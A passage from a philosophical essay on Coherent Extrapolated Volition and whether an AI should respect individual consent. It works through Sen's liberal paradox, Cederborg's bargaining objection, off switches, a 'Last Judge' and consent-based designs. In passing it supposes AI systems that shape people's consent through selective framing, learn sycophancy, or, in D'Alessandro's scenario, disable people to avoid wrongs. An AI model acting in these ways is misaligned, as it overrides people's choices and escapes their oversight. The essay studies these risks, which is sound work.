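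The argument is convincing about the programmers' mistakes. Even "each person decides about their own life" needs a rule for noise, shared houses and children, and a bad rule could last forever. But the hatch lets humanity leave a collective procedure if enough people want to, and Rovner, as a member of the minority, can't leave by himself. In an individual arrangement, people could still agree to join a collective, and it would fail to include everyone only if some refused. So part of what Yudkowsky counts as being unable to go back is that people could refuse their consent.

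A collective procedure can also take steps that are hard to reverse. The selfish 80% that Yudkowsky worries about might exclude the other 20% from later decisions, and the 20% could not then vote to reopen the question.

An obvious response to Rovner's worry is to write a few rights into the AI. Yudkowsky refuses because an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and choosing which of those people to trust would give the programmers control over humanity's future. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. But he acknowledges that if some rights really are inalienable, people will say afterwards that nobody should have put them to a vote.

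Yudkowsky's own tastes favor Rovner's position. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky 2008), he describes himself as strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagines a good superintelligence setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background, but believes he has no right to program this preference into it.

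The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that an AI built to follow a process that considers everyone's wishes would still be following its designer's wish. Many people would regard building it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to split a pie into three shares is morally different from someone who takes it all, even though both act on their own values. That seems right as a defence of his fairness, but the other two people may also have wanted to be asked who should divide the pie.

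### Ada, Ben and Sen's theorem

The problems so far have come from majorities, but in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that individual choice can conflict with agreement even between two people who agree completely on the point in question. His example involved two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it applies equally well to medical consent.

Suppose an AI has one dose of a treatment that permanently removes embarrassment. Ada thinks embarrassment keeps people considerate, so she wants nobody to take it. If someone must, she would rather take it herself than let Ben have it, because she already finds him difficult. Ben would like to take it, but he would rather Ada did, because he thinks she needs it more.

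| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Nobody takes it | Ada takes it | Ben takes it |
| Ben | Ada takes it | Ben takes it | Nobody takes it |

The AI follows two rules. Each person decides about their own treatment, and if both people prefer one outcome to another, the AI treats it as better. Then:

1. The outcomes "nobody takes it" and "Ada takes it" differ only in what happens to Ada, so Ada decides between them. She prefers nobody. "Nobody" is therefore better than "Ada".
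2. "Ben takes it" and "nobody takes it" differ only in what happens to Ben, so Ben decides. He prefers to take it. "Ben" is therefore better than "nobody".
3. "Ada takes it" and "Ben takes it" differ for both of them, so neither decides alone. But both prefer that Ada take it. "Ada" is therefore better than "Ben".
4. Putting these together, "nobody" is better than "Ada", "Ada" is better than "Ben", and "Ben" is better than "nobody".

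The ranking is circular, so whatever the AI does with the dose, its own rules imply that it should have done something else. Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule for combining preferences can guarantee a best option if it accepts every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and lets at least two people each decide between some pair of options. A similar proof works even if the two people's pairs have no option in common.

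If the AI just asked each of them, Ada would say no and Ben would say yes, so it would give Ben the dose. The AI would have treated no one without permission, yet both of them would rather it had treated Ada. The third comparison is the only one on which they agree, and their agreement there counts against the result of asking each of them separately.

CEV takes into account how strongly people feel, and this can break the circle. Suppose Ada and Ben each score their favourite outcome at 10 and their least favourite at 0, and the AI adds the scores. "Nobody" gets 10 from Ada and 0 from Ben. "Ben" gets 0 from Ada and less than 10 from Ben. "Ada" gets 10 from Ben plus Ada's score for her second choice, so it always wins, and the AI would treat Ada even though she refused.

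A theorem by John Harsanyi supports adding scores. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post, raised an objection from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine preferences. In the top comment, a reader replied that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant than Kenneth Arrow's. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and the group all meet standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. In a sum, however, Ada's refusal counts only as a score, which a large enough score on the other side will outweigh.

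A veto over proposals doesn't protect Ada's refusal either. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a game for choosing a restaurant, in which anyone may veto a suggestion by making a new one. Suppose Ada suggests that nobody take the dose. Ben vetoes this and suggests Ada. She can veto that only by suggesting Ben, which she likes even less, so she ends up with the treatment. To protect her refusal, the veto has to apply specifically to her own treatment, which brings back the first line of the proof.

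### Ignoring wishes about other people

Ada and Ben might avoid the circle if each cared only about their own affairs. Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what people get themselves, from *external preferences*, about what others get. He argued that a utilitarian count of preferences should leave out the external ones, because otherwise some people influence the result twice, once through what they want for themselves and again through what they want for others.

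If the AI ignores external preferences, it counts only Ada's wish to avoid the treatment and Ben's wish to have it. The first two comparisons stay the same, but in the third, both wishes are now better met if Ben takes the dose. The circle disappears and Ben gets the treatment, just as he would if the AI had asked each of them.

This assumes that someone can separate the two kinds of preference. If Ada shares a flat with Ben, her wish not to live with a shameless flatmate is about both her own home and him. It also assumes that wishes about others are mostly a nuisance. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that many people have preferences about the whole world, and that these are the ones that really matter to an altruist.

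Wishes about others also provide much of the support for consent. Joan's friends would be outraged if the AI changed her orientation against her will, and their outrage is an external preference. If the AI excludes it along with her neighbours' disapproval, her refusal loses that support. Her refusal would still be enough if the AI let her decide. But if the AI adds up personal preferences, it would count those of anyone who stood to gain from changing her and ignore the objections of people who merely thought it wrong.

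### Letting Ada waive her right

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people keep their rights but should be able to give them up when using them would backfire. If Ada uses her right to avoid taking the dose, Ben will use his right to take it himself, which Ada likes even less. Her right therefore no longer counts under Gibbard's proposal. Ben's right still counts because it protects him from his least favourite outcome, so using it can't leave him worse off. Without the first comparison, "Ada" is better than "Ben" and "Ben" is better than "nobody", so Ada takes the dose.

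If Ada really makes this bargain, there is little to object to. She knows what she is giving up and what she gets for it, and people make similar trades all the time. But under Gibbard's rule, her preferences alone determine whether she would do well to waive her right. An AI could apply the rule without talking to her, and it would then be relying on hypothetical consent. The actual Ada might refuse on principle to bargain over Ben's character, even though she would like the result.

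The bargain also has to last. If someone makes a second dose next year, Ben will still want it, and unless the AI holds him to the bargain, Ada will have given up her embarrassment for nothing. By then she may not mind, since the treatment could have removed her objection to it.

Preferences about consent can help here if the AI describes the outcomes more fully. "Ada takes it" could mean that she agreed to take the dose or that the AI dosed her in her sleep. She may prefer agreeing to take it over Ben's taking it, but prefer Ben's taking it over being dosed in her sleep. Ada and Ben then agree that it would be better for her to accept the bargain, but no longer agree that the AI should treat her without asking. The AI therefore has to offer her the bargain and accept her answer. This works as long as extrapolation doesn't remove her wish to be asked.

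### Hoping that extrapolation removes the problem

Sen's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of preferences, but CEV needs to work only for the preferences people would have after extrapolation. A small change in Ada's or Ben's preferences would be enough to break the circle. If Ada came to prefer that Ben take the dose instead of her, or Ben came to prefer taking it himself, they would no longer agree on the third comparison, and Ben would take the dose.

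The reasons Yudkowsky gives for expecting coherence apply well to this case. Ada may be wrong about how a shameless Ben would behave. Ben may be trying to improve Ada because he dislikes something in himself, and he might be ashamed of that if he were better informed. If they had grown up farther together, they could both have learned to tolerate each other.

All this assumes that wiser people interfere less. Ben's wish could also come from affection, and it might grow stronger as he learned how much happier the treatment would make Ada. Extrapolation would then turn his vague opinion about her into a clear and well-supported one, which counts for more under CEV. With billions of people and many possible treatments, some pairs like Ada and Ben would probably remain.

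CEV could leave those cases alone, since Yudkowsky says an AI must never force volitions to cohere. But the result would then depend on who has the dose. If the AI keeps it, nobody takes the treatment, which is Ada's first choice. If the pharmacy has it, Ben will buy it, which is Ada's last choice.

### People who want to harm others

Ada and Ben are meddlesome but don't want to hurt anyone. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg 2023) considers a small group that does want to hurt people. That version, on Arbital, adapts philosopher Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, which he designed for someone unsure which ethical theory to follow. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, and they can use most of their influence on the decisions they care about most. When delegates represent people instead, a small minority that strongly opposes cruelty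 to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from the cruelty.

The delegates bargain rather than simply count votes. They negotiate as though a lottery would pick one person to decide everything, with each person equally likely to be chosen. No lottery takes place, but delegates judge any deal by whether it is better than what they could expect from one.

Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something better than their small chance of winning the lottery. The others are terrified that the fanatics might win, so they agree to a lesser punishment for themselves, and everyone votes for it even though almost nobody wanted it.

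Yudkowsky discusses the objection using a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99%, a good future is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If the 99% leave the result to the lottery, their expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% the entire future in return for not being tortured.

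Having fewer fanatics doesn't solve the problem if the punishment can get worse. With one fanatic in a billion and a hell worth −1,000,000,000,000, the others can expect a loss of about 1,000 from the lottery, so they would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −900 to avoid it. Cederborg argues that the only limit on the lesser punishment is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse, and a superintelligence probably could.

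In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start bargaining from such a lottery. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it anyway.

The concession covers the lottery but not the rest of CEV. The 2004 text contains no lottery, and a wish to torture 99% of humanity would meet too much opposition to cohere. Cederborg replies that without the lottery, any solid majority in the parliament could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

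Cederborg also has a broader objection that doesn't depend on the parliament. Any AI that does what a group wants will adopt some preferences about Joan, and she will have almost no influence over which ones, because she is one person among billions. He proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' threat then disappears, because their wish to punish heretics no longer counts. Cederborg thinks an AI with this rule would no longer be doing what a group wants, so no version of CEV can include it.

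A defender of CEV could say that extrapolated humanity might adopt the rule for itself, but Joan would then have influence over preferences about her only because the others had granted it. Yudkowsky's case against writing in rights also applies, since programmers who added the rule would have to define which preferences are "about" Joan. For example, they would have to decide whether a wish for a quiet street counts if she plays the trumpet.

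A reviewer of Cederborg's post found its focus on a specific flaw useful, but thought a smaller example would have made the flaw clearer, such as five people dividing up cake and spankings, who could also get a bad result if one of them was a sadist. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence's final values would be nearly as tidy as this parliament. The doubt is fair as a prediction, but it doesn't make the parliament a better goal.

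Extrapolation might also leave no fanatics to bargain with. Someone who thinks heretics deserve hell may do so because of religious beliefs they would give up if they knew more. Cederborg deliberately sets this possibility aside by assuming that the delegates represent people perfectly. It is reasonable to hope that most fanatics would change their minds, but under the lottery practically all of them would have to.

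Arbital has its own filter for a related danger, that 90% of extrapolated humanity is selfish and would let people create and enslave artificial minds. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then check whether the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors approve the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare and volitions if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volitions rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. Anyone who complained about being left out would be objecting to the kind of one-sided act they would have committed themselves.

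That filter would probably remove the fanatics, but it would keep Ben, who cares about Ada and only wants her to be happier. Cederborg's rule would keep him too, because his wish expresses concern for her well-being. If Ada believes the treatment would be bad for Ben, her wish counts for the same reason, and Sen's circle returns. Joan's neighbours could also say, some of them sincerely, that they are thinking of her happiness.

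One could tighten the rule by dropping the exception for concern, so that every preference about Joan would need her approval. She would presumably approve of a stranger's wish to save her from drowning, though an infant couldn't approve of anything. But the rule depends on what Joan *would* approve of, so if the extrapolated Joan gave in to her neighbours, their wish would count, even though the actual Joan had told them to leave her alone.

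## Could consent limit the procedure instead of being one of its results?

Under CEV, Joan's refusal protects her only if extrapolated people think it should. Yudkowsky expects a Bill of Rights, but it too would exist only because extrapolated humanity had chosen it. Designers could instead make consent a limit on the AI that applies regardless of what extrapolation recommends.

It isn't obvious why a good AI would need such a limit. An AI that has learned people's values correctly will ask them if they value being asked, and there seems little point in forcing it to if they don't. AI safety researchers face the same objection to *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. One reply is that such limits are insurance in case the AI misjudges what people value. A rule against acting without people's permission would prevent many of the worst results, and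 it may be easier to teach than everything people care about. But it will sometimes hold back an AI that has understood people perfectly.

Consent matters for more than insurance against extrapolation errors. Few people want a correctable AI for its own sake, but many want the last say over their own bodies even when someone else would choose better. This is sovereignty in Enoch's sense, and it would still be needed if extrapolation were perfect.

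Two of Ruth's imaginary treatments are good tests of a limit based on consent. She refuses the singing treatment, which would replace her love of singing with contentment in a quiet life, but she would be glad of it afterwards. She asks for the ambition treatment but would regret it.

### Stopping where the person would readily agree

One design applies Yudkowsky's rule for friends to the AI, though he did not do so himself. The AI could then act on a person's volition only where the person would readily agree with it.

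Ruth already has the facts about the singing treatment and still refuses, so the AI must not give it to her. Whether the AI should grant her request for the ambition treatment depends on how she would react to learning that she will regret it. If she would readily change her mind, the AI should decline. If she would ask for it anyway, the rule gives the AI no reason to overrule her.

The word "would" weakens this rule, because an AI could satisfy it by forecasting Ruth's reaction to an explanation that it never gives her. If the AI has to explain and then wait for her answer, the rule becomes a requirement for actual consent. Yudkowsky doubted that CEV should explain itself at all. He guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies, and he wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". It's reasonable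 to worry that people who can look up their own considered opinions will stop forming them, but if the AI helps without explaining anything, Ruth has no proposal to agree to.

The AI would also need a rule that protects other people. Fred wouldn't readily agree that he should spare Steve, so the AI couldn't stop the killing on Fred's behalf. It would have to act for Steve's sake, which is the better reason.

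### Giving "no" more weight than "yes"

The 2004 text first proposed a different limit, which includes the cheesecake rule. Under this limit, the AI needs more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to rule one out, and the narrower the range of futures that people want to avoid, the less agreement it needs to rule them out.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of distance reduces the strength of a yes by half and of a no by a tenth. Ruth's present refusal of the singing treatment has a strength of 6 and is at no distance, so it still counts as 6. The treated Ruth's approval has a strength of 7 but is two steps away, so it counts as 7 × 0.5² = 1.75. The refusal outweighs the approval, so the AI does not treat her.

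Suppose Ruth's present request for the ambition treatment has a strength of 5. The treated Ruth's regret has a strength of 7 and is again two steps away, so it counts as 7 × 0.9² = 5.67. That is more than 5, so the AI refuses her request. If a no faded as quickly as a yes, the regret would count as only 1.75 and she would get the treatment.

This is still a weighting, not a veto. If an AI could make the treated Ruth approve of the singing treatment with a strength of 70, her yes would count for 17.5 and easily outweigh her refusal. Pettigrew's weighted average had the same problem.

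It can also be unclear which wish is the "no". Ruth's wish to keep her love of singing rules out a fairly narrow range of futures. Someone who insists that nothing on her street may ever change is also saying no, but she is ruling out almost every future, so it seems right that the rule requires far more agreement before the AI obeys her. The rule helps less when a person's present and extrapolated selves each refuse what the other wants.

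Yudkowsky soon made this weighting optional, along with other rules, because he feared making the procedure too hard to change. His worry was reasonable, because a procedure that responds mainly to objections also tends to preserve its programmers' mistakes. But if the rule is optional, extrapolated humanity can drop it, and the treatment of Ruth's refusal again depends on the procedure's result.

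### The Last Judge

The Last Judge would be a real person who could only approve the predicted outcome or stop the AI, and whose refusal would count regardless of the extrapolation's result. Yudkowsky suggested choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded. He wasn't sure that the finished theory would require a judge, and he thought it would be hard to set one up safely.

The judge's power resembles the power Yudkowsky leaves to the programmers. They may not adjust a running CEV to get results they prefer, since that would amount to taking over the world, but they may shut it down until the AI has irrevocably started. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he writes. Anyone may decline to help build a CEV, and humanity is then no worse off.

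The judge's approval resembles consent, but it comes from very few people and covers an entire predicted future. If that future is very good for everyone except Ruth, the judge can't approve it with an exception for her. A yes-or-no answer from every living person would provide about eight billion bits of information, while the judge provides only one bit.

Judges also can't rely on their own horror. Yudkowsky thinks a good future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today, and he suggests that humanity might abandon private property or upload everyone's mind to a computer whether they like it or not. A judge who vetoed everything shocking would veto every good future, but one who learned to discount shock might approve the forced uploading. The Last Judge is a sensible check for disasters that anyone would recognise, but a poor way to protect one person's refusal.

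### Requiring actual consent

The simplest limit would forbid the AI to change anyone without that person's valid consent. The AI then couldn't give Ruth the singing treatment. It could give her the ambition treatment once she knows she will probably regret it, but it wouldn't have to.

CEV also has a place for actual decisions, but only once people are wise enough that their decisions and their volitions hardly differ. Yudkowsky expects that to happen, and people's direct votes could then settle things. He thinks this would follow from extrapolation without a special rule. But Ruth would get the final say only when the AI had little reason left to disagree with her, and a right to refuse matters most when they disagree.

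A strict version of the rule would let Ruth die of her burst appendix if she arrived at hospital unconscious, so almost everyone would add an exception for patients who can't answer and haven't refused.

### A helper with nothing to maximise

A golem, an artificial creature, might suffer at every moment but say it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering has a reason to kill it, while someone who wants to satisfy its preferences doesn't. A third view is that nobody else should decide whether the golem lives, though one could offer it a painless way to die and let it choose.

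A second golem shows how the last two responses differ. It hates its existence and would prefer to die, but it can't admit this to itself and sincerely believes that it loves life. It might discover the truth if it thought for long enough, so an AI that follows extrapolated wishes might kill it. Giving more weight to a "no" doesn't help, because the golem's refusal to die conflicts with its extrapolated self's refusal to live. The third response still protects the golem. A friend may talk to it about what it wants, but shouldn't set out to convince it that it wants to die.

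AI safety researchers have sketched a household robot along these lines. At first it does nothing but watch its owner, until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet. It watches because it couldn't otherwise tell what she agrees to, and prominent warnings on the packaging tell her that it will. She can permit it to ask what her commands mean, or invite it to suggest ways of helping. It doesn't pry into her private life, even when the answers would be the most useful thing it could learn, because her agreement to talk about chores doesn't cover that.

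The robot doesn't need spoken permission for everything. If it knows that she takes cream in her coffee, it adds the cream, since otherwise she would have to approve every movement of its arm. But it has to be surer of her consent when more is at stake. If it did 500 small things a day and was 99% sure that she consented to each, it could expect to do about five that she hadn't agreed to. That error rate is tolerable when the mistakes are about coffee, but it would be alarming if the robot were performing surgery.

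This robot would treat Ruth much as an AI that required her actual consent would, except after she refuses. An AI that tries to make her life go as well as possible, but needs her permission, still has a reason to get her to say yes. The robot isn't trying to make her life go as well as possible, so it has no such reason. This seems to me the best idea in any of the four designs.

Using consent as a limit doesn't avoid the hard parts of extrapolation, though. The robot must still work out what Ruth believes, to tell whether she is informed, and what she wants, to tell whether she consents. If its definition of informed consent is slightly wrong, the error may also last. A roughly corrigible AI has some reason to become more corrigible, since people would prefer that, but the robot has no similar reason to correct its definition.

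| Design | Singing: refused, later endorsed | Ambition: requested, later regretted | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop where she would readily agree | No treatment | Treatment only if she would still want it after hearing about the regret | A forecast of her reaction |
| Weight "no" above "yes" | No treatment, unless her later approval is strong enough | Usually no treatment | The weights given to her present and later selves |
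| Require actual consent | No treatment | The AI may treat her once she knows about the regret | Her answer |
| Cooperate without maximising | No treatment, and no campaign to change her mind | Treatment once she understands the regret | Her answer, or strong evidence of it |

The designs mostly give the same result for singing but different results for ambition. Only the weighting regularly protects Ruth from her own request, and it does so by letting the preferences of a self who doesn't exist yet override hers.

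### When the AI can shape the answer

Requiring consent helps Ruth only if her answer is her own. Someone with enough power over another person can shape any sign of consent, even by accident.

A babysitter who knows a child well can predict what the child will notice, feel and ask for in the garden or in the kitchen. Even if the sitter wants only to respect the child's wishes, choosing where to take the child determines what the child will wish for, because every place influences those wishes.

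Suppose an AI has ten ways of describing the singing treatment to Ruth, and each has an independent 20% chance of winning her agreement. If it picks one at random, she agrees 20% of the time. If it can predict her reactions, it can win her agreement whenever at least one description would work, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. None of the ten has to contain a lie. Even an AI with no wish to exploit this has to say something, knowing how she will answer each version. It could choose at random, but her answer would still depend on which ten descriptions someone had written.

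Rewarding the AI for making people feel free to choose doesn't help much either. Powerful people who dislike flattery have a similar problem, because the flatterers they keep around are the ones who don't sound like flatterers. *Position* reviews evidence that AI models trained on people's approval learn to agree with users even when they should correct them. An AI trained on people's reports of feeling respected could likewise learn to elicit those reports whether or not it respects them.

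Much simpler systems already influence people without arguing with them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the information they saw altered the emotions they expressed. They also cite a randomised study before the 2018 American election, in which losing access to Facebook made people follow the news less, become less polarised and report greater well-being. These results don't show that software could talk a singer out of singing, but neither study involved a system that could model one person in detail and talk to her for months.

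Banning manipulation while allowing honest persuasion would help, but D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw this line well (*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, 2024). Philosophers often define manipulation as influence by deception or pressure, but a superhumanly persuasive AI might not need to deceive anyone, and it is unclear how much pressure is too much.

Researchers have suggested several responses to the babysitter's problem. The most direct is to avoid large differences in power. CEV can't do this, since it begins with a superintelligence, but a partial version may be possible. An employee finds it hard to refuse her boss's advances because he also controls her career. By the same reasoning, an AI that proposes a treatment to Ruth shouldn't also control her income, news and access to other advisers.

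Another suggestion is that the AI should increase people's power by giving them more options and telling them how to use those they already have. This help could easily feel patronising, so people might set the terms on which they receive it. But those terms would be preferences about consent, and the AI could shape them too.

Consenting once may also not be enough, because people need to be able to learn more, complain and change their minds. Being able to change her mind would help Ruth with the ambition treatment if the AI could reverse it, because she would regret the treatment and ask to go back. It wouldn't help with the singing treatment, because the treated Ruth would never ask. If the singing treatment wore off after a month, Ruth could decide when she loved singing again and remembered the quiet life. Her decision then would be a much better test of her wishes than her gratitude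 during the month, though she would still have to agree to the trial.

One reply accepts that consent will often be missing. A good babysitter distracts a baby from danger without negotiating, and a superintelligence that cares about people might reasonably do the same when a danger is too complicated for them to understand. On this view, the case for consent depends on each person being the best judge of their own well-being, which would no longer be true once a superintelligence existed. A related suggestion is that respecting choices is appropriate among equals, and that with babies and animals it is more fitting to care about their welfare.

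The comparison with babies doesn't fit Ruth very well, because she understands what she is refusing. And Enoch's claim to the salt didn't depend on his being the best judge of his health. Even on that reply, people should choose for themselves when they can understand the alternatives and want to decide. The reply is strongest for decisions that nobody could explain to them, and a superintelligence might face many of those.

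### When a consent rule forbids too much

Shaped consent can make the rule too weak, but the rule is also too strong if taken literally. A robot that walks to the shop for bananas slightly disturbs the air, and months later a hurricane may hit one city instead of another. Nobody thinks the robot needed that city's consent, but it certainly would have needed it if it had chosen its route to steer hurricanes. The rule therefore has to specify which effects require consent. Being foreseen can't be enough to make an effect require consent, since a superintelligence might foresee a great many effects.

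Requiring everyone's consent would not work for anything that affects everyone. If one person in a billion objected to a plan to end ageing, about eight people would object, and any one of them could block it. The AI could instead ask only the people an action affects, but that would still be everyone if the AI shapes the whole future.

D’Alessandro describes a more surprising consequence. He is examining *deontology*, the family of moral theories based on duties and permissions, as a guide for AI. Some of these theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. From this, several philosophers, including Shiffrin, have derived an argument against having children:

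1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without their consent.
2. Having a child causes the child to undergo serious harms, such as illness and grief.
3. The child can't consent beforehand.
4. So there are strong moral reasons against having the child.
5. People who never exist have no rights, so remaining childless wrongs nobody.

D'Alessandro is concerned about what a powerful AI might do if it accepted this argument. He doesn't defend the conclusion himself. Most people who reached such a conclusion would suspect a mistake, but he thinks we can't rely on an AI to do so.

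The danger depends on what the AI does with the rule. An AI that merely refuses to help create people is a nuisance, and its owners will probably replace it. But an AI that wants to minimise the wrongs it will commit over its whole existence, and expects people to use it to settle the galaxy, might disable the living to avoid helping to create future people. D'Alessandro compares roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now with estimates of 10²³ or even 10³⁸ future people. Even an AI that refuses to wrong anyone along the way could persuade humanity to stop having children and so die out by consent. D'Alessandro would count this as a tragedy, much as we do some suicides under pressure.

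The argument is easier to answer if the rule covers only changes to a person. Creating Mara doesn't change her, so the rule would allow her parents to have her. But once she is born, it would forbid almost everything they need to do for her, even changing her nappy, because a newborn can't consent. The obvious solution is to make an exception for people who can't give informed consent, but this is dangerous because adults can't understand everything a superintelligence does either. If the exception also applies to them, the rule would stop protecting them where the AI is most powerful.

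Uncertainty makes strict rules even harder to follow. Almost any action carries some chance of seriously harming someone who hasn't agreed to it, so an AI that had to avoid every such chance could do almost nothing. A threshold would let the AI act when the risk to each person is low enough, say no more than one in a million. But if it imposes that risk on eight billion people, it can expect to harm 8,000 of them. D’Alessandro points out that a threshold also gives the AI no way to choose the lesser of two forbidden acts, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. Philosophers have proposed more careful rules, but he reports that none has won wide acceptance.

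These objections are strongest against an absolute rule covering every effect on every person. They are weaker against a rule that forbids the AI to deliberately alter the body or mind of a competent adult who refuses. That rule still protects Ruth and Joan, and it leaves infants, emergencies and the weather to other principles.

### Limits that don't come from extrapolated wants

Anyone who proposes such a rule still has to explain why an AI should obey it if extrapolated humanity would reject it. Several recent proposals would limit AI without reference to what idealised people would want, and their answers to this question succeed to varying degrees.

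In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences. They propose that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. The norms for a medical AI would presumably include asking patients first. Because the norms get their authority from agreement, consent applies to the rules even where nobody asks Ruth about a particular decision.

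*Position* objects that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. In Daniel's town, the norms for a doctor might include pressing gay patients to change. The agreement also may not be real. If an AI works out what people would agree to, Dworkin's complaint about hypothetical contracts applies again. D’Alessandro raises a similar worry about theories based on principles that nobody could *reasonably* reject, since an AI certain of its own principles might dismiss every objection as unreasonable.

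*Position* proposes a fixed "floor" instead. The AI should aim at competence, meaning it solves the user's problem, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't satisfy these constraints, it can decline the task. Cultural differences and legitimate disagreements about values belong above the floor.

The paper gives a fairly full account of the floor's authority, using three arguments. First, each part of the floor is judged by something other than a population's preferences: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the AI believes, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Second, the paper argues that these qualities are useful for almost any goal, as Rawls thought certain basic goods were useful for almost any plan of life. Third, it describes the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This last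 argument is much closer to extrapolation than the other two.

The honesty constraint protects part of consent. An AI judged only by results might learn that exaggerated promises make patients take their medicine. *Position* therefore forbids such lies outright, whatever their benefits. Ruth would at least hear the truth about her treatments. But consent itself isn't one of the minimum requirements. Competence depends on the user's goal, and the user might be a hospital or a government. A law that allowed doctors to overrule every patient could be predictable. An AI might then treat Ruth against her will and be honest with her about it.

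One could try to add consent by the same argument, since being able to refuse interference is useful for almost any goal. That shows why Ruth would want a right to refuse, but not why someone who wants to change her should respect it. The argument for honesty has a similar gap.

Kanwal and Tran want an AI to improve people's well-being under five constraints that limit how it may influence their preferences. It should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against their deeper values, leave the person able to endorse what happened, limit how far it shifts their preferences, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and preserve their options when it is unsure what they want.

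The constraint about endorsement doesn't protect Ruth's refusal, because it measures her dissatisfaction by the preferences she has at the end of the period. The singing treatment therefore passes and the ambition treatment fails. The constraint resembles the final-reward objective in Carroll and colleagues' model.

The limit on influence does better. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between the preferences Ruth is expected to have under the AI's plan and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The AI must keep Δ(t) below a fixed maximum at every step and keep its sum over all steps within a budget B. A treatment that removed her love of singing would probably exceed the per-step maximum immediately.

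Small lasting changes also use up the budget. If the AI moves Ruth's preferences by 0.1 and they stay there, each month uses another 0.1, and a budget of 5 runs out after 50 months. Over a long enough period, the rule therefore forbids almost any permanent influence, including the kind a good teacher has, unless the baseline already includes it. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education.

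The formula also has a loophole, because it compares *expected* preferences. Suppose Ruth's love of singing is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the AI tosses a coin to either raise it to 10 or reduce it to 0. The average is still 5, so the measured influence is zero. Designers could close the loophole by measuring the size of the change in each possible outcome before averaging.

Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but the constraints bind the AI whether or not the person holds any such preference. They say that their list reflects normative choices and is "not uniquely correct". They also accept that intervention may be needed when someone's preferences are developing under addiction or discrimination. They explain what the limits are for but leave open who may set the baseline and the budget. If Ruth sets them, the AI can influence her choice, and if someone else does,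 she may never have agreed to them.
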